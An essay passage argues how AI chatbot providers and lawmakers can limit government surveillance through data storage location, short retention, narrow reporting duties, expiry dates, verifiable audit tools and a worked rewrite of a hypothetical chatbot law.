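Storing data in another country can help protect users. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing a government order about press coverage of the Tiananmen anniversary out of the country. Yahoo had given the authorities information about his account. When Yahoo later prepared services for Vietnam, it assessed the human-rights risks and decided to run the services from Singapore, where the Vietnamese police could not easily get the data.

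Vietnam's data localization rule requires the companies it covers to store some data in the country. Other governments have used such rules forcefully. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not storing Russians' data in Russia. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a data center run by a state-owned company, and moved the encryption keys to China too. Before that, Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get the data.

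A company can comply with a data localization law more safely if it keeps little data. It might store account names in the country but delete chats within days. If the law also sets a long minimum retention period, the company can't do this and has to obey, fight the law or leave the country. Storing data abroad has risks too, since a Vietnamese user whose chats are in California is safer from the police in Hanoi but within reach of American intelligence agencies.

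### Narrow duties, expiry dates and assessments

A duty to report "harmful" use lets the police decide later what counts as harm. A short, closed list prevents this. It could cover, for example, only sexual abuse images of children and specific threats to kill. The list should describe the acts directly instead of referring to crimes under local law, which may include insulting the president. Ministers should not be able to add to it by decree. The drawback is that companies would not have to report a new kind of serious harm until the legislature added it. A parliament that obeys the government can still change the list, but it has to do so in public.

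An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a power. After the September 11 attacks, the United States used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. The section lapsed in June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. Expiry dates do much less where parliament approves whatever the president wants. Egypt's state of emergency needed regular renewal, yet it lasted from 1981 to 2012. A company can build its logging system to stop on a set date and stay off until someone publicly justifies restarting it, although a useful safeguard could then lapse through neglect.

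Human-rights assessments do little to reduce safety beyond causing some delay, but companies often do them too late. Facebook published one on Myanmar in November 2018, more than a year after the army began driving hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. It found that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Yahoo's assessment for Vietnam was more useful because it came before the launch and changed where the company stored data. A company should decide in advance which findings would stop a launch, since it will be tempted to explain them away later.

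### Protections that outsiders and users control

All of these measures rely on the company to keep its word. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, calls on researchers to develop protections that other people can check or use themselves.

They propose audit logs that add a mathematical proof each time an AI system runs. Journalists could use the proofs to verify that the operator had followed its stated rules, without seeing anyone's data. (O'Gara and colleagues have a similar aim for reports from AI chips.) They also propose more differential privacy, and explanations with guarantees, such as a fixed limit on how much a person's religion can change a risk score. A defendant could use such a guarantee to challenge the score, if the court was willing to consider it.

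Their third proposal, tools for resisting surveillance, is the best suited to places with weak institutions because people can use the tools without anyone's permission. Examples include software that scrambles faces in photographs or disguises internet traffic. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that these tools could set off an arms race that leads to heavier surveillance, and that disadvantaged people may benefit least. The tools would also help some criminals hide.

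One objection is that policy matters more than technology. Barez and colleagues reply that many regulators can't tell whether an opaque system complies with the law, so a rule is hard to enforce without technical evidence. Their argument is convincing for a city like Amsterdam, where officials acted on evidence of bias, but much less so for Xinjiang, where the authorities already know what their system does.

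Barez and colleagues also favor running models on people's own devices. This removes the company's log, so the police have to seize each person's phone or computer, which is hard to do to a million people. But nobody can then watch for misuse or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The benefit seems to outweigh the risk for a model that helps with letters and homework, but not for one that can find new ways to break into power stations.

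### Rewriting one rule

Suppose a country has two million chatbot users who each have 20 conversations a week, and a law requires the provider to check every user's government ID, keep all chats for one year and report "harmful" use to the police.

The ID clause could instead read: "Before turning on features restricted to adults, the provider must accept a proof of age that reveals nothing else about the user. The provider must not require a name or phone number, or keep the proof." Children still could not use the adult features. Banned users would be harder to keep out, unless the provider also used permanent pseudonyms. Users who pay by card would still be identifiable, so the provider should also accept prepaid vouchers.

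The clause on chats could become: "The provider must delete chats within seven days, or within 30 days if its safety system has flagged them for a harm listed in this law. It must encrypt stored chats and split the key between independent holders in other countries." Users could save chats they want to keep on their own devices. The provider would hold up to 40 million recent chats instead of about two billion. If the system flagged one chat in 10,000, the provider would also hold roughly 13,000 older, flagged chats.

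The reporting clause needs the most change. It could read: "If a human reviewer believes that a user is about to kill or seriously injure an identifiable person, the provider may warn that person or the emergency services. It must not report other conversations to the police. It must publish the number of reports twice a year." This version allows reports but doesn't require them, because a duty to report would force the provider to trust police who may torture people. The provider might also have only an IP address to give the police, which might not be enough to save someone. Child abuse images would need a separate clause directing reports to an independent clearinghouse.

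| Clause | What an abusive government obtains from the original | What it could still obtain from the rewritten rule | What it could obtain by ordering changes to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names and ID documents of two million users | The issuer's list of people who asked for proofs, plus IP addresses and card payments | ID documents from everyone who logs in after the order |
| Chats | About two billion conversations, all linked to names | About 40 million conversations, most without names, if enough key holders cooperate | Every conversation after the order |
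| Reports | Names of people whose use the police consider harmful | A few reports of imminent violence, and totals | Reports on any subject the government chooses |

The last column shows the limits of the rewritten rule. A government that controls the provider can undo the whole rule within weeks. But it can't recover the two billion conversations the provider has already deleted, and it has to order the provider to build something new, which is harder to do quietly than asking for a file.

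### Lost evidence and secret orders

The rewritten rule would sometimes let a killer escape. If the police found a suspect two months after a murder, the chats in which he planned it would be gone unless he had saved them. The original rule would have kept them. Investigators would still have his phone, his messages and any witnesses, as they did before chatbots existed, but this evidence won't always be enough.

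Letting the provider preserve a particular account once there is a specific reason to suspect its owner could recover some of this evidence. This is a good compromise where independent judges approve such requests, and a country with careful police might also reasonably choose a longer retention period. Where the police approve their own requests, I would not trust the exception to stay narrow, because they could have every critic's account preserved.

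States, including democracies, can also order companies to remove protections. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British customers its strongest encryption for cloud backups after the government secretly ordered it to provide access. Barez and colleagues admit that determined authorities can "coerce data at collection points, outlaw perturbation tools or ignore audit evidence". Still, Apple's design meant that the company could not hand over backups it was unable to read, and that its customers found out something had changed.

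### Different products in different countries

If a government insists on the original rule, a company can offer a reduced product. It might turn off memory so that the chatbot builds no profile of the user, or keep its staff out of the country so that the police have no employees there to threaten. It can also withhold the service entirely, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in mainland China.

A company that leaves a country avoids becoming an informer, but its users may be no safer. Someone in China who can't use ChatGPT will probably use a Chinese chatbot, whose provider must report illegal activity of any kind. Some governments would be glad to see foreign services go, so threatening to leave gives a company little bargaining power with them. In August 2025, Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messaging app,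 on new phones.

A foreign company should usually stay if it can keep few records and refuse improper demands, even if its product is worse than the one it sells elsewhere. It should leave if staying means building a system to find the government's critics, because its users would then be no safer than with a local competitor, and the government could use the company's presence to look respectable.

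Any such policy requires companies to judge governments. Companies already do this, for example when a foreign government asks OpenAI for data, although many people would rather they didn't. It would be fairer to ask the same few questions about every government, such as whether an independent judge approves demands for chats, whether users can challenge those demands, and whether the state imprisons people for protected conduct.

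The company would have less to judge if it used the stricter design everywhere and made exceptions only for countries that passed the test. Mistakes would then more often slow an investigation than lead to a wrongful arrest. Countries that failed would be offended, and some might retaliate. Companies have a commercial reason to be lenient toward large markets, so an independent body should apply the test and publish its reasons.
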